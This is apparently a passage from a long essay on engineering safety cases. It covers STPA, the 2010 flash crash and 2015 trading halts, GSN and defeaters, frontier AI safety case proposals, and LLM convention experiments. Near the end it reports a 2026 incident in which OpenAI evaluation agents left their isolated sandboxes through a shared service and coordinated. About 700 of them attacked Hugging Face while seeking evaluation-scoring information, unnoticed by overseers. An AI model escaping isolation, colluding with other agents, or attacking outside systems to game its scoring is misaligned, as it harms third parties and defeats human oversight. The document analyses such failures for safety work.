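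She agrees with the sceptics that safety emerges from interactions, and Dekker and colleagues cite her on this point. She concludes that engineers should control the interactions. They set constraints on the system's behaviour, for instance that the density at the head of the stairs must stay below a certain level, and make somebody or something responsible for enforcing each one. An accident then means that the enforcement failed. The engineer needn't list every route to a crush, because one constraint can block many of them.

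Leveson calls her method of hazard analysis STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It has four steps, shown here for the stadium:

1. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is a crowd too dense for people to move freely. Each hazard gives her a constraint, in this case a maximum density.
2. She draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what information comes back. The safety manager directs the stewards, the computer controls the turnstiles, and the sensors report to the computer.
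3. She looks for unsafe control actions. For each command, she asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Admitting people to a full concourse is unsafe. So is shutting the turnstiles when the stand behind them is on fire.
4. She works out how each unsafe action could come about. Why might the computer calculate that there is room when there is none? A sensor may have failed, or people may be coming up the stairs.

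By asking the last question, she can anticipate the returning crowd without thinking of hail. She can then install a sensor that detects which way people are moving, which works equally well if they turn back because of a fight in the street.

STPA still depends on the analyst's imagination, because the analyst may leave out a loss in the first step or a possible cause in the last. A constraint is also useless if nobody can enforce it in time, as with the minimum number of control rods at Chernobyl.

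### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated. Their staffs gave their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

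At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The selling had also spread to shares, because traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them.

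The short-term traders who normally bridge the gap between sellers and buyers could not absorb such an order. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. They could pass contracts on to others, but that adds to the volume on which the program based its sales. In a simplified model, suppose that other trading amounts to V contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the program sold s contracts in the last minute, it sells 0.09(V + ms) in this one. Its sales then settle at

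s = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m).

This is about 10% of V when m = 1 and 90% when m = 10. If m exceeds about 11, sales grow every minute until the order is complete or something interrupts it. The quantity 0.09m plays the same role as the branching ratio k in a cascade of falls. The model shows how a sensible-looking rule can cause sales that trigger more sales, but it does not establish how much of the crash happened that way.

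Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fastest traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This fits Dekker's picture of an accident in which people do their normal work, although the slower market makers behaved differently.

Other accounts emphasized different factors. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit, since bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous and buyers were already scarce. These accounts are compatible, because an order that is small compared with a day's trading can still be enormous compared with the demand left at 2.45.

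But other claims about the crash conflict, and evidence can help decide between them. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a data company, argued that the seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the selling and found that half of the orders were of this kind. So Dekker and colleagues seem right that several accounts can be worth having, but too pessimistic about choosing between accounts that conflict on facts.

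### Stopping a fall without knowing its cause

The futures market had a safeguard that did not depend on any of these explanations or require anyone to know about the mutual fund. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales when the price drops to a set level and so can push it down further. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's computers detected that such orders were about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, prices stabilised, and the recovery began, though one episode can't prove that the pause caused it.

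Some individual shares continued to fall. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2.40 p.m. prices. These were roughly 0.3% of the about 7.1 million trades that SEC and CFTC (2010) counted in that period in their preliminary data.

On 20 May 2010, two weeks after the crash, the chair of the SEC said staff were still investigating the cause but already working with the exchanges to limit price moves in individual shares. A trial of trading pauses began in June. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the commission approved a more refined system, called limit up-limit down, on 31 May 2012.

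*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how the pauses worked. Each security had a reference price, which followed its average price over the last five minutes. For most of the day, the larger securities could trade only within 5% of that price. The band was twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading and the last 25. If the best available price stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security paused for at least five minutes. These rules applied whether a fall was caused by bad news, a faulty program or something nobody had thought of.

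The rule limits only how fast a share price can fall, because the reference price follows the market down. If trades come at a steady rate, a share can lose nearly 2% a minute without reaching the edge of the 5% band, which adds up to roughly 40% in half an hour. The rule gives buyers time to react, but it doesn't guarantee that any will buy. A separate circuit breaker pauses the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close.

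### 24 August 2015

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, amid worries about the Chinese economy, the new safeguards halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

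SEC staff published a study, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its main findings. In the opening minutes, a surge of selling met very few buyers, and orders near the market price for exchange-traded products were more than 90% below normal. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9.35, five minutes after the official start, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is difficult when many of those shares have no current price.

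The late openings, which some fund companies blamed, can't be the whole explanation. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that a fund of Nasdaq shares also fell much further than the shares it tracked, although those had opened on time. According to the article, when trading resumed after a halt, NYSE Arca, an exchange where many funds trade, let prices move only within a narrow band. A fund that had fallen too far could therefore recover only slowly, which may have caused further delays.

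A poor reference price could also prevent a recovery. If a fund's opening auction produced no trade, the rule used the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell as the reference price. For example, if a fund worth $40 had a highest offer to buy of $20 and a lowest offer to sell of $42, the midpoint would be $31, and a 10% band would run from $27.90 to $34.10. The fund couldn't trade at $40, and returning buyers would push its price to the top of the band and trigger a halt. The exchanges later found that most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction, and an amendment corrected the rule from 18 July 2016, according to the SEC. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that differences in when and how the exchanges responded had made matters worse.

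The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered because it relied on an index that used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. If half of an index has fallen 8% and the other half still has Friday's prices, the calculated fall is 4%. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that the official index fell by at most 5.2%, while the shares in the largest fund that tracks it had lost 8% at live prices. The circuit breaker did not work as its designers intended, though nobody can say whether a 15-minute pause would have helped.

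Gerig and Murphy compared the funds that paused with those that didn't. The quarter of funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. A fund's size and its usual trading volume, volatility and quantity of orders made no consistent difference, so an analyst would have learned little from them about which funds were at risk.

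Gerig and Murphy used four factors to perfectly separate 20 similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't. Two of the factors, the surge in trading and the loss of orders, can be measured only on the morning itself. Because the model was fitted afterwards to so few funds, part of its success may be due to chance.

### Protection from causes nobody listed

McDermid and colleagues wrote *Safer Complex Systems* for Engineering X, a programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. They distinguish controls that designers build in from those that people use while the system runs, and consider governance and management as well as technical work. On 24 August, each exchange could check its own rules, but only someone looking across all the exchanges could notice that the rules didn't match.

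The turnstiles and the price bands are both caps that work regardless of the cause. A cap also blocks harmless changes, as the bands did when they slowed the funds' recovery. It can fail by relying on a bad measurement or by moving the danger elsewhere. Turnstiles that protect the concourse keep people in the stands, so the engineer needs a way to let them out in a fire.

A safety margin reduces usable capacity. If the concourse can safely hold 1,300 people and the engineer sets the limit at 900, the margin can absorb the 200 people who ran in from the hail, but on every dry evening spectators wait longer than they need to. Managers may then start to treat the margin as spare room. Dekker and colleagues describe how NASA, under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, gradually reclassified foam strikes on its shuttles from a flight risk to a maintenance issue. Each decision could seem reasonable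 at the time, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after a foam strike.

The engineer can also monitor the assumptions behind her explanation. She writes down each one, chooses a measurement that would show if it has failed, and decides beforehand what the staff will do in that case.

| Assumption | Measurement | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The turnstiles slow down as the concourse fills | People admitted each minute | Shut them by hand |
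| People use the stairs only to leave | Direction of movement on the stairs | Stop admitting people |
| The model includes every way in and out | Camera count compared with the computer's count | Stop admitting people and look for the cause |

The last check can reveal that a mechanism is missing even if nobody has identified it. If a camera shows 500 people and the computer's figure is 100, the model has left something out, and the staff can stop admitting people before they learn what it is. The camera has to be independent of the turnstile sensors, or the same fault may make both counts wrong.

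False alarms are the main cost of monitoring. If 20 monitors each give one at 1% of matches, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm at a given match is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

Staff who hear an alarm at almost one in five matches may start to ignore the alarms. A less sensitive monitor gives fewer false alarms but later warnings. A monitor can also track the wrong quantity, as the circuit breaker did on 24 August.

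Staged deployment and isolation cells limit the harm from any cause by exposing fewer people to it. For the stadium, this would mean selling fewer tickets. But some dangers appear only at full scale, and a half-empty stadium won't show how people behave at the top of the stairs when it is full.

After the flash crash, the exchanges undid some of the damage by cancelling many of the most extreme trades. Cancelling a purchase can hurt a trader who bought shares at the bottom and has already resold them, because he has then sold shares he doesn't own. Traders who expect cancellations may also stay away when the market most needs buyers. Nobody can reverse an injury, so the stadium's staff have to correct dangerous conditions before anyone is hurt. If the concourse becomes dangerous four minutes after people start running back up the stairs, and the staff need five minutes to notice and clear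 it, they will be too late.

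## How an explanation enters a safety case

The stadium's engineer now has a proof about her turnstiles, a record of quiet evenings and a list of assumptions to monitor. She still has to convince an assessor that these support a claim about future matches, and her explanation of how the concourse fills gives the reason they do.

### Why a drill counts for a match day

Suppose the person making the safety case tests the turnstiles on a Tuesday morning. She blocks the stairs, sends 400 volunteers towards the concourse and sees the turnstiles slow down as it fills. Her claim is about Saturday nights, when thousands of strangers leave at once, so an assessor may fairly ask why the drill is relevant. She can answer that the turnstiles respond only to the number of people on the concourse. But if the concourse stayed safe because the volunteers were polite and hung back, the drill is almost worthless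 as evidence about Saturday. The assessor would see the same result in both cases, so he needs the explanation to judge which other conditions it applies to.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" for a statement that justifies the step from evidence to a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists causal or explanatory arguments among five types of argument, and mechanistic evidence among seven types of evidence, so an explanation can appear in either place. A reading from inside the turnstile controller is evidence. The statement that the controller would react the same way to any crowd is a warrant, so it belongs to the argument and needs its own support.

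### Drawing the argument

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, in the early 1990s, partly under Toulmin's influence. A GSN diagram shows a safety argument with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

| Element | What it contains | Example |
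|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The concourse never holds more than 900 people |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Compare the inflow with the room left |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The report on Tuesday's drill |
| Context | The setting of the claim | Match days, with the turnstiles in use |
| Assumption | A statement that the author leaves unsupported | People use the stairs only to leave |
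| Justification | Why the author chose this claim or strategy | The regulator accepts a head count as a measure of crowding |

No goal may support itself, even indirectly, and an assumption applies to the whole branch of the argument below it. One of SCSC's examples is an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated all the hazards, on the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". Justifying that assumption could take an engineer years. The diagram makes the assumption easy to find but no more likely to be true, and SCSC points out that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

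The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the notation as a way to explain how the evidence supports the claim, which is different from explaining how the system works. A company can draw a diagram that leads from "the software passed 300 tests" to "the software is safe" without knowing why it passed.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step of a safety argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a steward's count of 950 people on the concourse last March. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the camera at the drill missed small children. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. For example, the drill may have gone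 exactly as reported, but the volunteers all came through the turnstiles, and on match days people also come back up the stairs.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to their approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want arguments to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. "The turnstiles slowed down on Tuesday, so they will on Saturday" isn't deductive, but it becomes so if the engineer adds the premise that no difference between Tuesday and Saturday affects how the turnstiles respond. Adding the premise doesn't make her more certain of the conclusion, but it states the assumption she is unsure about. An assessor can then challenge that assumption, and she has to defend it with her explanation.

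Bloomfield and Rushby also require a justified belief to be indefeasible, roughly meaning that no overlooked fact would overturn it. Nobody can be sure of meeting this standard for a complex system. In practice, the people writing a case must search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes one way to search, by writing a counter-case that argues the system is unsafe. This should reduce confirmation bias. The paper also repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement, so a figure such as θ, the probability that an explanation is right, can be only part of an assessor's judgement.

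An author can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system so that it no longer applies. Otherwise she has to declare it as a residual doubt, and whoever approves the system accepts the risk. Until she does one of these things, the claim under attack has no support, and neither do the claims that rest on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example in which a company claims to detect every novel cyber attack within one day. For the sake of the exercise, the paper treats what remains of a defeater as minor because it concerns how quickly the company detects attacks, not whether it can. I would not accept that in a real case, since the claim is about speed. The company should change "one day" to a figure it can defend, then check whether the rest of the argument still works.

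Authors can also misuse defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" ones. An author could, for example, list objections she knows she can answer, making a weak case look well tested. The paper recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each decision to include or dismiss a defeater, so that a reviewer can reopen the question if circumstances change. Finding serious defeaters still depends largely on the people involved. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted defeaters into seven broad categories because engineers had no structured way to search for them. There is also no settled way to calculate how much an answered defeater should raise an assessor's confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this a research topic and says that engineers often just judge whether the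 doubt is still significant.

### A thousand agents in cells of twenty

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses 1,000 software agents, grouped into 50 cells of 20, to handle refunds. Agents sometimes produce false statements, such as "refunds no longer need a receipt", and other agents may act on them. The shop's engineer wants to claim that at most 20 agents will act on a false statement that starts in one agent.

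She explains that an agent can pick up another agent's error only by reading something that agent wrote, and only the 19 others in the same cell can read it. If every agent the error has reached is in cell 7, only agents in cell 7 can read what they have written, so the next agent to pick up the error is also in cell 7. The error therefore never leaves the cell. This is the same reasoning as for an invariant set, and it holds even if the error spreads to every agent in the cell.

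| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No cell has more than 20 agents | The list of running agents |
| An agent picks up errors only from what it reads | The design of the software |
| Only an agent's own cell can read what it writes | Access permissions and a drill |
| Nobody changes these arrangements without repeating the checks | Records of changes |

She assumes that each error starts in a single agent and that her list of the places where agents can write is complete.

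For the drill, she builds a test copy with three cells. She plants 1,000 harmless false statements, one at a time, each with its own code phrase, and searches the other two cells for them. None gets across. If the 1,000 trials are independent, she can be 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 statements of this kind would escape. But if the agents in the real system make 10,000 errors a day, that still allows up to 30 escapes daily. To claim that no error escapes, she also needs the explanation that the other cells have no permission to read the statements. Without the drill, she would have only the designers' word that those permissions work.

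She also has to generalize from three cells to 50, which means from three pairs of cells to 1,225. How well the same drill result supports this depends on how the barriers were set up. If one program sets the permissions for every cell by the same rule, a test of three pairs is good evidence about the rest. If a technician set each pair by hand and made a mistake in one out of 100, about 12 pairs in the real system would be open, and the drill would still have a 97% chance of finding nothing wrong.

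### Three doubts about the cells

An assessor asks whether the cells share any memory. They all use one customer database, and agents can add notes to a customer's file. An agent in cell 7 could note that a customer needs no receipt, and an agent in cell 31 could read the note a week later. This rebuts the claim that only an agent's own cell can read what the agent writes. The drill missed the problem because each cell in the test copy had its own small database. The engineer can easily test this doubt by checking who may read and write each shared store and planting a false statement in each one. She can then assign each customer to one cell, block access from the other cells and repeat the drill.

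The assessor next points out that all 1,000 agents run on the same language model. If the model reads 3/4 as 4 March when customers mean 3 April, agents in every cell will refuse valid refunds on the same day, although no error has spread between them. The engineer's claim is still true, because it covers only errors that start in one agent. But her safety case can't use it to argue that at most 20 agents will ever go wrong together. She can look for shared flaws by sending the same unusual requests to every cell and counting how often the agents make the same mistake, though she can't try every request. If she ran ten cells on each of five different models, a flaw in only one model would affect at most 200 agents. The models may still have flaws in common, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

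The remaining doubt is about channels that nobody has noticed. For example, an agent might email a customer, who pastes the email into a new request that goes to another cell, or an employee might copy a useful-looking tip from one cell's records into another cell's instructions. Agents may also find routes themselves, as supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026. The engineer can ask a team to try to get a message out of a cell, and close every route it finds. Even if the team finds none, there may still be one it missed. She should declare this as a residual doubt, estimate how likely an escape is, and limit what it could cost. If the payment system lets each cell pay out no more than £2,000 a day, a false statement that reaches all 50 cells costs at most £100,000 a day in refunds, whichever route it took.

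The shop may also not control its own model because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier of a language model can update it without the system owner's agreement. An update would not change the permissions, so most of the argument would still hold. But a more capable model might find a way out that the old one had missed, so the engineer would have to repeat the team's attempt.

### "We understand it, so it is safe"

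Suppose the shop had no cells, and each agent that acted on an error passed it on to three others on average. The engineer might understand perfectly how errors spread in this system, and what she understood would be that a single error can reach most of the 1,000 agents. A manager who said "we understand it, so it is safe" would be right about the understanding and wrong about the safety. To draw his conclusion, he needs three premises:

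- The explanation is true of the system as it actually runs.
- If the explanation is true, the harm cannot happen in the way it describes.
- Nothing that the explanation leaves out can cause the harm.

His statement covers at most the first premise. The second can be false while the first is true, as in the shop without cells, and the third is false when a customer pastes an email into a new request. Even the first is often less certain than people think, as the design documents for the Chernobyl reactor showed.

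The engineer doesn't know why the agents produce false statements, and her argument about the cells doesn't require her to. This works as long as the agents can't get around the barriers. If they are capable enough to look for a way out, the safety argument has to cover what they would try, and for that she needs to know how they work internally.

### Proposals for frontier AI

People disagree about whether developers can make such arguments for the most capable AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the first proposals for how they could. A developer would state which outcomes are unacceptable, justify its assumptions about how people will use the system, and divide the system into subsystems, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors it. It would then argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. Finally,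 it would look for ways interactions between subsystems could cause one, and argue that these are also unlikely.

For a complex system, most of the difficulty is in that last step. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment as an example of an acceptable limit. If a developer divides this equally among 50 subsystems, each may contribute 0.002%, but nothing is left for their interactions. If it reserves half for interactions, each subsystem may contribute only 0.001%, and the developer has to show that the interactions contribute no more than 0.05%. Testing subsystems separately can't show this, so the developer needs an explanation of how they affect one another, like the one for the shop's cells.

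Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument that a system is safe. The first is that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and the second is that the developer's controls would prevent one. The third is that the system is trustworthy, meaning it would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. The fourth is that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as systems become more capable.

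Buhl and colleagues' proposal, published later in 2024 as *Safety cases for frontier AI*, requires the argument to explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, so a list of test results would not qualify. The paper also sketches a case in which the developer has to show that the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. A record of safe operation would have to last about 30 million years to show this with 95% confidence, so the developer argues instead that the system lacks the necessary capabilities. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools and instructions people use with the model, after which the developer has to write a new one. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A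 developer that runs many copies of a model would also have to argue that the copies don't gain dangerous capabilities by working together.

### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues argue that these proposals use the name "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In other industries, a safety case covers the system's whole life. The proposals for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model and, according to Feakins and colleagues, treat the model as safe because its developer has found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, so its safety case includes more than the fact that it didn't crash during tests.

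They also criticise a published template that links evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks, with no argument in between. GSN allows an author to connect a claim straight to evidence, which is reasonable for a claim like "no cell has more than 20 agents" that anyone can check against a list. But when a claim covers every cyber attack that people might invent, an assessor most needs to see the argument that this template leaves out.

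Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators can weigh it against the developer's safety case. Haddon-Cave had suggested risk cases as a replacement for safety cases after the Nimrod inquiry, and Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. I find this objection less convincing, because a risk case would serve much the same purpose as the counter-case in Assurance 2.0. Independent experts also have less reason than the developer to choose objections that are easy to answer.

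Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) had already proposed an alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their safety case combines arguments about the AI model, the wider system that uses it, and ethical trade-offs such as the one between safety and privacy. They object to judging a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. For example, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis could needlessly recommend a drug to raise the blood pressure of a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and nobody would find that hazard by studying the model alone.

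The shop's cells have the same limitation. "At most 20 agents" limits how far an error spreads, but twenty agents that wrongly refuse refunds do much less harm than twenty that mishandle drug pumps. A developer that releases a general-purpose model can't examine every use, because its customers keep inventing new ones. The developer could set limits on what the model does and state the conditions under which those limits hold. Each customer would then have to show that the conditions apply and that the remaining errors are tolerable.

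The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases themselves. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. A company that has to argue for a conclusion may well start looking for support and stop looking for problems. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long criticised such "paper safety", and that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply shows that safety cases can avoid this problem, but not that a company in a hurry to release a model will use them properly.

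### Is the science ready?

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* argues that nobody can yet make a sound safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, because the basic science is missing. It compares trying to make one now to estimating the risk of a nuclear reactor without knowing nuclear physics. The US nuclear regulator asks designers to show that a new reactor would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years on average, and publishes a guide to the techniques and assumptions they may use. Engineers can calculate this for an unbuilt reactor because physicists have measured how neutrons behave in its materials. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating what a new model will do.

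The comparison is fair for claims about a model's own behaviour, such as that it will not deceive its users, but less fair for claims that depend on barriers around the model. The shop's engineer can check who has read access to a file without any theory of language models, and the payment system enforces its limit whatever the agents do. Mature science also doesn't guarantee a good safety case. Nuclear physics was well established by 1986, but the people who ran Chernobyl still relied on a false account of how their reactor would behave.

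### OpenAI's statement on training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

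The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this type of training, not how people use the model afterwards. Feakins and colleagues found the opposite gap in earlier proposals, which concentrated on release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi did not know whether OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An assessor would still need to see the arguments, including why evidence from a closed training environment should hold once the model has access to more tools and more people.

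## Populations of AI agents as a test

The online shop's refund agents are invented, but people have already run large groups of real AI agents. In laboratory experiments, groups of up to 200 agents agreed on a shared name, as an existing theory of conventions predicted. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working alone found one another during a test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company's computers. In each case, we can ask what people could explain, what they forecast and what they could have ruled out.

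### Agreeing on a name

People often settle on a convention, such as shaking hands, without anyone deciding it for them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language-model agents do the same. Their paper, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025.

In the main experiment, each group consisted of 24 copies of one model. A computer repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group, so it had no reason to seek agreement with anyone except its current partner.

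The researchers took their predictions from the naming game, an older mathematical model in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says a word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words, and if not, the listener adds it. Each match removes that word's rivals, so a word that gets ahead by luck tends to get further ahead until everyone uses it.

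Language models don't follow this rule, but they behaved much as if they did. Groups built from each of four models settled on a single letter, and for three of the models this happened by the fifteenth round. Groups also agreed when they had 200 members and when the list had 26 letters. The naming game did less well on other questions.

| Question | Answer from earlier theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
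| Will the group agree? | Yes | Yes |
| How does agreement grow? | Slowly, then quickly | Much as predicted |
| Which letter will win? | Each is equally likely | Some won much more often than others |
| Can a determined minority change the convention? | Yes, if it is large enough | Usually, but one model's groups switched without any |
| How large must it be? | 10% to 40% of the group | From 2% to 67%, depending on the model |

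As with the universality classes of physics, the theory gave the shared behaviour but not the numbers an engineer would need.

### A bias that the simplest test missed

The failure to predict which letter wins is the most useful for safety. Some outcomes were easy to explain. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred A from the start. But groups also favoured particular letters when individual agents had shown no initial preference.

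The researchers traced this effect with two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, a version of Meta's Llama model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By its third game, it picked M 56.3% of the time.

After two games, an agent is likely to have one of eight histories, which form four mirror-image pairs. If it treated the letters alike, its chance of choosing M after one history and its chance after the mirror image would add up to 1. The actual sums were 1.397, 1.095, 1.010 and 1.004, so the average chance of choosing M was

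(1.397 + 1.095 + 1.010 + 1.004) / 8 ≈ 0.563.

Most of the excess comes from agents that failed to match twice. An agent that played M against Q, then switched and played Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that played Q against M, then M against Q, went back to Q only 45% of the time. Once M has a small lead, agents meet it more often in successful games, and the lead grows.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise even when individual agents have none. Agents with no history are unbiased, but the researchers examined the choices of single agents after particular histories and found that an agent that has failed twice is already biased. The behavior of individual agents therefore does explain the collective bias, provided that someone studies them in the states they reach while interacting. Testing only agents with no history misses the bias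 for much the same reason that tests in normal operation missed the danger in Chernobyl's reactor.

With two letters and a memory of five games, an agent can have 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories. An engineer could record how the agent responds to each one and use the results to simulate the group. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, histories. Agents that write to each other in ordinary sentences have too many possible histories to list in practice, so an engineer would have to run the group itself.

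Suppose M were harmful. A claim from the symmetry of the naming game that M wins in only half of all groups would have been wrong, because it assumed, without a check, that the agents treat the letters symmetrically. The engineer could instead leave M off the list and have the software reject any answer that isn't on it. The group then can't settle on M, whatever its biases.

### One stubborn agent, or sixteen

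The researchers also took groups that had long agreed on one letter and introduced agents that always used another. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% had been enough to change the convention. Some groups of Llama 3 agents switched when only 2% were committed, which is one agent in a group of 48. Llama 2 groups sometimes kept their letter until 67% of the agents, or 16 out of 24, were committed to the other. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker of two letters without any committed agents.

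These figures are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 groups were larger, and their agents remembered three games instead of five. For the other models, the researchers counted only changes within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might succeed with more time. Still, an engineer who used the human figure of 25% as a safety limit would have been badly wrong for at least two of the models.

The bias also appeared when the researchers used other instructions, replaced the letters with random strings, or used a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. They acknowledge that their agents met at random and that every group used copies of a single model, whereas real agents may work in fixed networks and come from different suppliers. They also cite experiments in which agents reached agreement without any reward, but only in groups up to a certain size.

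The 2026 studies of errors spreading between agents used more realistic tasks. Yu and colleagues' rankings, built from measurements of individual agents, support the view that single-agent tests are informative if they cover the right conditions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened when a much larger population got out of control. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, along with the messages the agents exchanged.

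In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can break into software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but all of them could install software from the same internal service. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to leave a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of them were looking for information on how the evaluation would score their work.

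Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the connection to the attack the next day.

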